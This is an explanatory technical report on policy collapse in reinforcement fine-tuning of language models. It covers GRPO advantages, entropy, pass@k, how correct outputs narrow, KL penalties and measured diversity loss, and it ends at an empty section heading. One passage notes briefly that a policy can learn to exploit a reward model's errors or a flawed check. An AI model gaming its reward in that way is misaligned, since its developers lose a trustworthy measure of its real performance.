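# Policy collapse in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models, and random action masking as a remedy

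## What is being trained, and what does it mean for a policy to collapse?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model writes its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to improve mathematical reasoning and coding, and to teach models to call search engines or hand work to other models. A common side effect is policy collapse, in which the model's probability concentrates on a few outputs or actions and other good ones become too rare to turn up during training. One proposed remedy, random action masking, withholds a random subset of the available actions so that the model has to try the rest.

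A model usually reaches this stage after learning to imitate worked examples. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, describes a search agent for which imitation was not enough. It learned from thousands of expert traces in which a person searched, found the results inadequate, and searched again with a better query. The model copied the style of the traces, but when given a real question, it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Reinforcement learning scores the outcome of an attempt and leaves the model to find the steps that lead to a good one, so the model can learn only from steps it actually tries.

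### Policies over text and over actions

A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, set out:

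$$\pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o$ the output (including the marker that ends it), $o_t$ its $t$-th token, $o_{<t}$ the output tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's weights.

Many tasks define a coarser set of actions on top of the tokens. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on chess. The prompt listed the legal moves, and a program extracted a single move from the reply. The starting position has 20 legal moves, so the policy there can be described by 20 probabilities, plus the probability of an invalid reply. The probability of each move is the total probability of all the replies that the program would read as that move.

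An action can also be a call to a tool or the choice of another model. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies models that can query a search engine and then continue writing with the results in view. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Conductor, an orchestrator model that learns to choose and instruct other models, called workers. Given one programming question, the Conductor printed the list [2, 0], with instructions for worker 2 to devise an algorithm and worker 0 to write the code.

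Wording and action can vary independently in all these cases. An orchestrator could phrase its instructions in a hundred ways and still send them all to the same worker.

### Rollouts and verifiable rewards

A rollout is one complete output or sequence of actions that the trainer samples from the policy. Each rollout receives a reward. The reward is verifiable if an automatic check computes it, for instance by comparing a final answer with a reference or by running unit tests. *DAPO* (2025), a report on large-scale training from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. The Conductor's reward is 0 if the program cannot parse the plan, 0.5 if the plan runs but ends in a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right.

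The older alternative is a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer, but a policy can learn to exploit its errors. A program is harder to exploit, but it may still check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of the research on policy collapse in language models concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt instead. The loop runs as follows:

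1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and keeps a frozen copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ rollouts from the frozen copy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
3. The reward function scores every rollout.
4. The trainer converts each reward into an advantage, the amount by which the rollout beat or missed its group's average.
5. The optimiser takes one or more gradient steps, which make the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. Then the loop starts again with the updated policy.

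The advantage of rollout $i$, whose reward is $r_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation.

If six of the eight rollouts in a group are correct (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} = 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.75)/0.433 = +0.577$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.75)/0.433 = -1.732$. This standard deviation divides by the group size $G$; code that divides by $G - 1$ gives +0.540 and −1.620.

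The six positive advantages and the two negative ones sum to zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this holds for every group, so raising one rollout's advantage lowers others. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it was the decisive step or a filler word.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies advantages in groups where nearly all rollouts get the same reward. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, more than four times that of a correct rollout in the group above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias towards such groups and describes a variant that omits the division. However, that variant gives less weight to hard questions where a few rollouts succeeded, which are arguably the most useful for training.

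The advantages then enter the objective that the optimiser maximises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t} L_{i,t}\Big]$$

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$L_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in rollout $i$, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in that rollout. The first line averages the contributions over the tokens of each rollout, then over the $G$ rollouts of the group, and finally ($\mathbb{E}$) over prompts and sampled groups. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy gives to token $t$, divided by the probability that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gave it. It starts at 1 and changes as the optimiser takes steps. The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where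 $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. At that value, the objective stops increasing once a token with a positive advantage is 20% more likely than it was at sampling time, or once a token with a negative advantage is 20% less likely. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still receives its full gradient.

The effect of clipping depends on the number of gradient steps per batch. *DeepSeekMath* took a single step, so every ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect, while *DAPO* took 16 steps.

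The last term is an optional penalty, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and estimated the divergence at each token as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. This estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Many later projects leave the penalty out. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and Nielsen and colleagues also trained the Conductor without the penalty.

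### Entropy and pass@k

Two measurements recur in the study of collapse. Entropy describes how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

A policy that picks each of four tools 25% of the time has an entropy of 2 bits. If it picks one tool 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If it always picks the same tool, the entropy is zero. Training dashboards normally show the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over positions. In *GRPO++*, a tutorial on training with GRPO, Wolfe recommends keeping this average in a middle range, because a very low value means little exploration and a very high one may mean the model is producing gibberish.

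Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. For each problem, sample $n \geq k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong. The final score averages over problems. Computing $1 - (1-\hat p)^k$ from the observed success rate $\hat p = c/n$ gives an estimate that is biased downward. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and $k = 5$, this formula gives 0.67 and the proper estimator gives 0.78.

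Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k at larger $k$ also depends on variety, since a second attempt adds little if it repeats the first. Two invented models show how one model can have the higher pass@1 and another the higher pass@k. Suppose three quarters of the problems in a set can be solved only with algebra and the rest only with a drawing. The right method always works, but neither model can tell which kind of problem it has. The spread model uses algebra 60% of the time and a drawing 40%, while the narrow model uses algebra 98% of the time and a drawing 2%.

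| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread model | 55.0% | 79.0% | 99.5% |
| Narrow model | 74.0% | 76.0% | 78.7% |

The narrow model scores 19 points higher with one attempt, but it is behind with two attempts and about 21 points behind with eight. If a training run turned the other model into the narrow one, a plot of single-attempt accuracy alone would show only an improvement.

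Entropy would reveal the change in this example, but it is not a reliable substitute for pass@k. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation (training a model on signals from a better-informed copy of itself), cites a case in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9 to 73.4 but cut its pass@16 from 83.6 to 78.5. The resulting model had higher token entropy than a GRPO-trained version that kept more functional diversity. Token entropy can be high because the wording varies, even when the model always takes the same approach.

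### Four things called collapse

The research literature uses "collapse" for at least four different events, and the names overlap.

This report is about narrowing, in which a policy concentrates probability on a few outputs or actions at the expense of other good ones. Petrenko and colleagues call it entropy collapse. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, call it diversity collapse and trace it to a feedback loop in which the most frequent correct answers gain most from each update. Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, because a policy that has found out what works should stop choosing at random. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, therefore counts a collapse only when entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. That is a sensible test to use during training, but it would miss the invented model above, whose accuracy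 was still rising as its alternatives disappeared.

A zero-advantage group is one whose rollouts all earn the same reward. Every $r_i$ then equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The cause may be a problem that is too hard or too easy, so a zero-advantage group does not imply that the policy has narrowed. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, report that this affected 28–45% of training batches on mathematical problems, across models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their metric counts groups within a batch, so the figure is probably better read as a share of groups. Over 245 training runs, the rate early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The terms are used loosely, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) applies "entropy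 collapse" to groups in which every answer is right.

Collapse can also mean that a training run becomes unstable and fails. Deng and colleagues tracked this in GRPO with a search tool. The probability of correct responses declined gradually between about steps 60 and 120, while the reward was still rising. Then the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward fell. Entropy rose sharply before the crash, and the models began to produce nonsense. Narrowing lowers entropy, so a remedy that raises it could well be wrong for this kind of failure.

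Finally, a model's reasoning can stop depending on its input. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse and separate it from narrowing with an identity from information theory:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$X$ is the input and $Z$ the reasoning text. $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how varied the reasoning is for a given input, which is roughly what an entropy plot shows. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. In template collapse, the variety stays high while the mutual information falls towards zero, so the model writes varied boilerplate that would suit any question. One test for this finds which of 64 prompts makes a piece of reasoning most probable. Under full template collapse, it identifies the right prompt only at chance, 1.56% of the time. Across the reported runs, final performance had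 a correlation of +0.39 with mutual information and a slightly negative correlation with the entropy measures, from −0.11 to −0.14.

Narrowing can produce zero-advantage groups. If a chess policy plays one particular move with probability 0.5, a group of eight samples will all be that move 0.4% of the time. At probability 0.98, this happens 85% of the time. Identical moves earn identical rewards, so the group provides no learning signal, and a policy that has settled on a mediocre move gets no push away from it. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for intervening on the set of moves.

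Training records are consistent with this account but do not rule out other explanations. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studies models that operate phone apps, compared the rewards within each group before and after training. The rewards were mixed at first, but after training the groups clustered at low variance, especially where nearly every rollout succeeded. The paper links this change to an almost deterministic policy. *DAPO* also found that the share of prompts with only correct answers grew throughout training. Rising accuracy would produce the same pattern without any narrowing, since eight different correct proofs earn the same reward. An engineer therefore cannot determine whether a policy has narrowed from a count of zero-advantage groups alone.

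## Why does group-relative training concentrate on a few outputs?

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward on a prompt equals the total probability of the correct outputs:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} \pi(y)$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^+$ is the set of correct outputs. Lochab and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that this formula does not determine how probability is divided among them. A policy that always gives the same correct answer has the maximum expected reward of 1, as does a policy that spreads all its probability over a hundred correct answers, or any mixture of the two. Even before the model is perfect, moving probability from one correct answer to another does not change the sum. The expected reward therefore favours neither narrow nor broad policies, and the outcome depends on how the optimiser reaches a high reward.

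### How a small lead grows

Lochab and colleagues trace this concentration to a four-step loop. They treat each $y$ as a cluster of outputs that share a reasoning strategy and model the policy as a softmax over these clusters. Each cluster has a score $z_y$, called a logit, and its probability is $e^{z_y}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all clusters.

The loop starts when the policy samples a group of $G$ rollouts. Output $y$ appears $G\pi(y)$ times on average, so likelier outputs appear more often. Chance also makes the counts uneven. Even if three correct answers start out equally likely, eight correct rollouts cannot split evenly among them.

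The gradient then amplifies the difference. GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, $A^+$, so an answer that appears four times gets four times the push of an answer that appears once. With learning rate $\eta$, the average change in an answer's logit is proportional to the probability it already has:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_y] = \eta\, A^+ G\, \pi(y)$$

Subtracting this expression for two correct answers gives the third step, in which their probability ratio drifts apart:

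$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^+ G\, \big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big)$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $y_1$ is ahead, and it grows with the lead. The derivation treats $A^+$ as a constant, but it depends on how many rollouts in the group were correct. The conclusion still holds because, for any given number of correct rollouts, they are divided among the correct answers in proportion to probability on average, so the more probable answer still gets the larger push on average.

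Finally, the policy loses rare answers. An answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ appears at least once in a group of $G$ rollouts with probability $1-(1-\pi(y))^G$, or roughly $G\pi(y)$ when $\pi(y)$ is far below $1/G$. With eight rollouts, an answer at 1% appears in 7.7% of groups and an answer at 0.1% in 0.8%. An answer missing from the group gets no direct update, and its probability usually falls as the sampled correct answers become more likely.

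Lochab and colleagues call this last step irreversible, which is a bit strong, because a rare correct answer will eventually be sampled and then earn a positive advantage. But a real training run offers few chances for this to happen. Their language-model runs used eight rollouts per prompt and two passes through the data, so an answer that stayed at 1% probability had about a 15% chance of ever being sampled.

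The paper compares the loop to a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The comparison probably understates the effect. Under the softmax update, the leading output's expected share rises, whereas in the classic urn a colour's expected share stays the same, because a colour with 60% of the balls gets 60% of the additions on average.

### One update, worked through

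As a hypothetical example, suppose a problem has three methods that always lead to the right answer: algebra, a drawing, and listing all the cases. The policy is a softmax table with one independent logit per output. Six of the group's eight rollouts are correct, so the advantages are again +0.577 for each correct rollout and −1.732 for each incorrect one. The learning rate is 0.1, and the update sums the rollouts' contributions rather than averaging them.

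| Output | Probability before | Samples | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (correct) | 0.500 | 4 | +0.231 | 0.575 |
| Drawing (correct) | 0.200 | 2 | +0.115 | 0.205 |
| Listing cases (correct) | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.091 |
| Wrong answer | 0.200 | 2 | −0.346 | 0.129 |

Each output's logit changes by 0.1 × its number of samples × its advantage. The gradient of a softmax log-probability also has a term that lowers every logit, but these terms cancel because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

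The update raised accuracy from 80% to 87%, as intended. But listing cases, which always gives the right answer, lost about 9% of its probability because it did not appear in this group. A method with a probability of 0.1 is missing from 43% of groups this size. The drawing's probability rose slightly, but its share of the total probability of correct answers fell from 25% to 23.5%. Even if listing cases had taken one of the drawing's two places in the group, its probability would have fallen to 0.097.

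*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proves the general rule behind the third row. When an update changes one logit, it multiplies the probabilities of all the other options by the same factor. So when other answers gain probability, an unsampled answer loses probability in proportion to how much it had.

An unsampled answer can also gain probability when sampled wrong answers lose it. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 0.8 and two correct answers have 0.1 each, and the group contains seven copies of the wrong answer and one copy of the first correct answer. With the same learning rate, the second correct answer rises from 0.100 to 0.118, because the update takes so much probability from the wrong answer. According to Lochab and colleagues' proof, unsampled answers always lose probability, but this case is an exception. On a hard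 problem, unsampled answers may only begin to lose probability once the model gets the problem right fairly often.

### The loop in a controlled experiment

Lochab and colleagues tested the loop in a setting small enough to observe the whole policy. The policy was a softmax over 20 possible outputs, with one logit per output, and three of the outputs were correct. They ran GRPO for 300 steps from each of three starting points, with five random seeds for each.

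When the probabilities of the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the output that was most likely at the start ended with the most probability in all five seeds. The entropy among the correct outputs ended at about 16% of its maximum, which corresponds to one output having roughly 96% of the total probability on correct outputs. With a much milder starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the initially most likely output again ended with the most probability in every seed. The entropy ended at about 32% of its maximum, which corresponds to roughly 90% on one output.

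The uniform start is the most informative because none of the three correct outputs had a lead, so the expected update was the same for each. The policy still collapsed in all five seeds, three times onto the first output and once onto each of the others. Sampling noise created a lead, and the loop enlarged it. In all these runs, the total probability of a correct output stayed high.

### When the push stops

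Eight correct rollouts make a zero-advantage group, so the push stops even if all eight use the same method. More generally, when $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the positive advantages add up to

$$nA^+ = \sqrt{n(G-n)}$$

For a group of eight, this is 4 with four correct rollouts, 3.46 with six, 2.65 with seven and 0 with eight. The pressure towards the leading answer is strongest when the model is right about half the time, and it disappears as the model becomes reliable. In the worked example, the chance of an all-correct group rises from 17% before the update to 33% after it, and at 99% accuracy it is 92%.

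How far the outputs narrow therefore depends on how quickly the model learns the problem. The leading answer can take nearly all the probability if the problem stays half-solved for a long time, whereas quick mastery can stop the updates while several correct answers still have a decent probability. Narrowing has no definite end, since a single wrong rollout restarts it for one update, but a finite run can easily finish before the collapse is complete. The final entropies of 16% and 32% in the experiment fit this, although they might have fallen further with more than 300 steps.

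When the model solves a problem every time, GRPO stops updating on it only if all correct answers earn exactly the same reward. Suppose an engineer adds a small penalty for length or cost, and seven correct rollouts earn 1.00 while an eighth earns 0.99. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as if the eighth rollout had been wrong, and the updates continue at full strength. Updates can also resume if training on other prompts shifts the policy on this one, as can happen in a language model.

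### From a table to a language model

The derivations above give each output its own logit. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) notes that this assumes a gradient step on a sampled token does not much affect the logits of the other tokens. In a language model, however, all outputs share the same weights.

The number of times each problem was repeated also differs, and this mismatch may matter more. The controlled experiment updated the policy 300 times on one problem, while each problem came up twice in Lochab and colleagues' language-model runs. A lead has little room to compound on a single problem in two visits, so most of the compounding would have to carry over between problems through the shared weights. That is plausible for habits that recur across prompts, such as a favourite method, tool or worker model, but much less plausible for the details of one proof.

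Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured some of this sharing. For each pair of outputs, they computed the inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. If the product is positive, rewarding one output also makes the other more likely. They did this for correct solutions that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and had another language model sort the solutions by method. The products were clearly more positive for pairs that used the same method than for pairs that used different methods, where they were weak or negative. Methods therefore behave somewhat like the separate rows of a softmax table, which supports treating clusters of outputs as the units of the loop. They compared only outputs for the same prompt, so the results do not show whether habits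 spread between prompts.

Huang and colleagues also prove a concentration theorem for GRPO and two variants. With high probability, after an initial period, the policy assigns nearly all of its probability on a prompt to one strategy. The proof requires that accuracy stay strictly between 0 and 1, that the learning rate be tiny compared with the clipping range, and that outputs be long, but not too long relative to the inverse of the learning rate. These conditions are close to common training settings, but the theorem describes behavior in the limit and does not give the size of the effect in a particular run.

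### What a KL penalty changes

Lochab and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero to isolate the effect of the advantages. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the same indifference, with infinitely many policies that all earn the maximum reward, and asks which of them the penalty would select. Let $a$ be the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and $v(y)$ the reward, 1 if $y$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $a$. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the unique optimum would be

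$$p_\beta(y) \propto a(y)\, e^{v(y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, so correct outputs keep the proportions they had in the base model. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of wrong outputs also goes to zero, and the policy approaches the base model conditioned on the output being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Of all the policies that are never wrong, this is the closest to the base model in KL divergence.

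In one of Dymetman's examples, the base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong answers 0.25 each. The filtered model gives the correct answers 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so their probabilities stay uneven but keep the same ratios to one another. If the base model hardly ever uses a correct method, the filtered model will hardly use it either.

In theory, then, a very small KL penalty is enough to prevent narrowing, but it only decides between policies with nearly equal reward. In the same example, a policy that always gives the first answer has a divergence of 2.30 nats from the base model, compared with 0.69 for the filtered model. (A nat is the unit of entropy and divergence with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The difference is equivalent to 0.064 of reward at $\beta = 0.04$ and 0.0016 at $\beta = 0.001$, so a slight gain in accuracy can outweigh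 it.

Dymetman shows this with two imperfect policies. One stays close to the filtered model and is right 93% of the time. The other puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and is right 98% of the time. With these numbers, the narrow policy scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both, but an optimiser can only reach it if the model being trained can represent it and the training path leads there.

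The first obstacle is that the policy may be unable to represent the filtered model. A model that writes one token at a time can easily memorise a single correct output, but to match the filtered model it has to get the proportions right at every branching point. For some checks, no model of this kind can do that. Dymetman built a small example with a vocabulary of three tokens and sequences of length three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The policy could see only the previous token, so it chose the last token without seeing the first. Dymetman computed all gradients exactly and started from a base model that was right about 35% of the time.

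| $\beta$ | Entropy (nats) | Where the probability went |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% on 000, the rest over about 18 other sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% on 000 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% on 000 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that the trained policy dropped. Dymetman attributes the collapse to the gap between what the filtered model requires and what the policy can represent. That explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but not from three to one. A policy that copies the previous token fits within the one-token limit and can produce 000, 111 and 222 in any proportion while always being right. For every positive $\beta$, the best mix of the three scores higher than 000 alone, but gradient ascent did not reach it.

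The second obstacle is the path training takes, and Dymetman has direct evidence for this. When the policy could see both earlier tokens, and so could represent the filtered model exactly, training from the base model with a small $\beta$ still collapsed. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate $\beta$ substantially reduced the collapse. Neither case involved sampling noise. The exact gradient itself favours whatever is already likely, as in the second step of the loop.

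Huang and colleagues identify a further limit, which would apply even to a perfect optimiser. Under a fixed KL penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy if that strategy's reward exceeds the runner-up's by a large enough margin relative to $\beta$. This is consistent with Dymetman's analysis, in which all correct outputs earn the same reward, because strategies usually differ in how often they succeed. If one method works 90% of the time and another 80%, a penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ on whole outputs multiplies the odds in favour of the first by $e^{0.1/0.04}$, or about 12. Concentrating on one strategy may suit a developer who wants only pass@1, but it can lower pass@k.

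### The covariance account of entropy decay

For *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

Their explanation starts from the softmax table. To first order, a set of logit changes $\Delta z_y$ alters the entropy by

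$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(y),\ \Delta z_y\big)$$

Under an ordinary policy gradient, the expected logit change is $\eta\,\pi(y)A(y)$, where $A(y)$ is the advantage of $y$. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(y),\ \pi(y)A(y)\big)$$

Entropy falls when outputs that are already likely under the policy receive high advantages, and rises when a rare output does. Base models are usually right more often when they are confident, so the covariance between an output's probability and its advantage starts out positive. Cui and colleagues found that this covariance shrank during training but stayed above zero, and that it was larger on prompts that were easy for the model.

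In the worked example, the first formula predicts that the entropy will fall by 0.079 nats, and it actually falls by 0.095. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* shows that rewarding an output lowers the entropy $H$ if the output's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises it if the probability is below. The threshold here is 0.295, so rewarding algebra lowers the entropy, while rewarding either the drawing or the listing of cases raises it.

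The evidence from real training runs is mixed. Cui and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak rank correlations between the two, and suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent while real runs use other optimisers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) examined intervals between neighbouring checkpoints from 11 runs that had not failed. A covariance approximation predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of the 44 intervals and explained 94% of the variance in its size. Comparing checkpoints probably averages out much of the noise between single steps, which could explain some of the disagreement. The covariance formula seems to describe entropy well over longer stretches of healthy training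 but poorly from step to step.

In both the covariance account and the four-step loop, probable outputs that earn rewards gain the most. In both, rewarding a rare correct answer would help by raising the entropy, but the policy has to sample that answer first.

Total entropy falls when a policy concentrates on fewer correct answers, but it also falls when the policy stops giving wrong ones. In the worked update, total entropy fell by 0.095 nats, while the entropy among the correct answers fell by 0.049. The natural policy gradient, a version of the training algorithm, separates the two effects completely. It changes each logit in proportion to the advantage alone, without the factor $\pi(y)$, so the logits of all correct answers increase equally and their probability ratios stay as they were in the base model. With exact gradients, such a policy would approach the filtered model, and its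 total entropy could fall a long way without changing those ratios.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the expected-reward objective itself, which a KL penalty only counteracts. Lochab and colleagues say that the objective is neutral and that the sampling and update steps cause the collapse. The natural policy gradient optimizes the same objective without favouring the most probable answer, so the objective alone cannot be the cause. Dymetman's exact gradients show that sampling noise isn't necessary either. The outputs narrow because the ordinary gradient weights each answer by its current probability while optimizing a flat objective. Small groups make the narrowing worse, because an answer that isn't sampled gets no credit under either the ordinary or the natural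 gradient.

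## How much diversity is lost in practice?

GRPO cut the variety of equations in correct answers by 8% to 35% in two small language models, depending on the benchmark. Results vary more when a policy chooses among actions. A drone controller ended up issuing the same command in every situation, while an orchestrator learned to prefer different workers for different kinds of task. These studies measure different things, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

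### Variety in mathematical answers

In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. They used groups of eight rollouts and a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), and trained the smaller model for five epochs and the larger for three. Before and after training, they sampled eight answers per problem on six benchmarks. These runs are the baselines against which the paper compares its remedy, which replays stored solutions.

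Their equation diversity score pools the equations from the eight answers:

$$\text{equation diversity} = \frac{\text{number of distinct equations}}{\text{total number of equations}}$$

Suppose each of the eight answers contains five different equations, for a total of 40. If no two answers share an equation, the score is 1. If all eight answers are identical, only five equations are distinct and the score is 5/40, or 0.125. A score of 0.4 is therefore closer to complete repetition than it looks.

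Like entropy, this score also falls when a model merely stops making mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with correct answers only, on problems with at least two of them:

| Benchmark | 0.5B before | 0.5B after | Change | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.38 | −35% | 0.57 | 0.39 | −31% |
| MATH-500 | 0.42 | 0.32 | −23% | 0.39 | 0.32 | −19% |
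| College Math | 0.39 | 0.32 | −17% | 0.38 | 0.29 | −23% |
| AMC | 0.58 | 0.52 | −10% | 0.53 | 0.43 | −18% |
| Minerva Math | 0.56 | 0.49 | −11% | 0.53 | 0.46 | −13% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.48 | 0.44 | −8% | 0.45 | 0.39 | −12% |

Diversity fell on every benchmark in both models. It fell most, by about a third, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that the models already solved fairly often, and least on the olympiad problems, which they mostly got wrong. GSM8K was not in the training data, so the drop there suggests that losing diversity on one problem also reduces it on others, through the shared weights.

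Filtering for correct answers can select different problems before and after training, and it may leave few on AMC, a small set of competition problems. The unfiltered scores avoid this and fell about as much as the filtered ones. For the 1.5B model, the unfiltered scores fell from 0.59 to 0.41 on GSM8K and from 0.51 to 0.44 on AMC.

Li and colleagues also used two measures that do not depend on equations. Lexical diversity is based on the share of distinct word sequences, corrected for length. Embedding diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between numerical representations of the answers. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the 1.5B model lost 21% of its lexical diversity, 27% of its embedding diversity and 17% of its equation diversity. But its pass@8 hardly changed (59.9% before, 60.2% after).

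A model can score high on these measures even when its accuracy is poor. In one comparison run, an entropy bonus on correct answers raised the 0.5B model's equation diversity from 0.51 to 0.99, but average accuracy fell from 20.9% to 5.3%. Filtering for correct answers did not reveal the problem, since the diversity score on GSM8K was still 0.99. The measures can also conflict. A method that favours improbable correct answers left the 1.5B model with less equation diversity than plain GRPO (0.29 against 0.40) but more embedding diversity than the untrained model. The GRPO result is more convincing because all three measures fell while accuracy rose slightly. Even so, equation diversity is only a rough measure of how much the methods vary, because the same algebra with different variable names can count as new.

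In the same paper, Li and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a lost method comes back. The policy was a softmax table of 300 responses, in which two sets of responses, called modes, were correct. They counted a mode as under-sampled once it contributed fewer than one rollout per group on average. This happened in 832 of 900 runs within 1,000 updates, and only 2.6% of those modes recovered in the next 200 updates. With groups of eight, a mode becomes under-sampled when its probability drops below 12.5%, at which point it still appears in about two thirds of groups. The decline is therefore hard to reverse well before the mode disappears from the samples. However, like Lochab and colleagues' controlled experiment, the simulation trains on a single problem for far more updates than a real run would.

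### Loss of whole strategies

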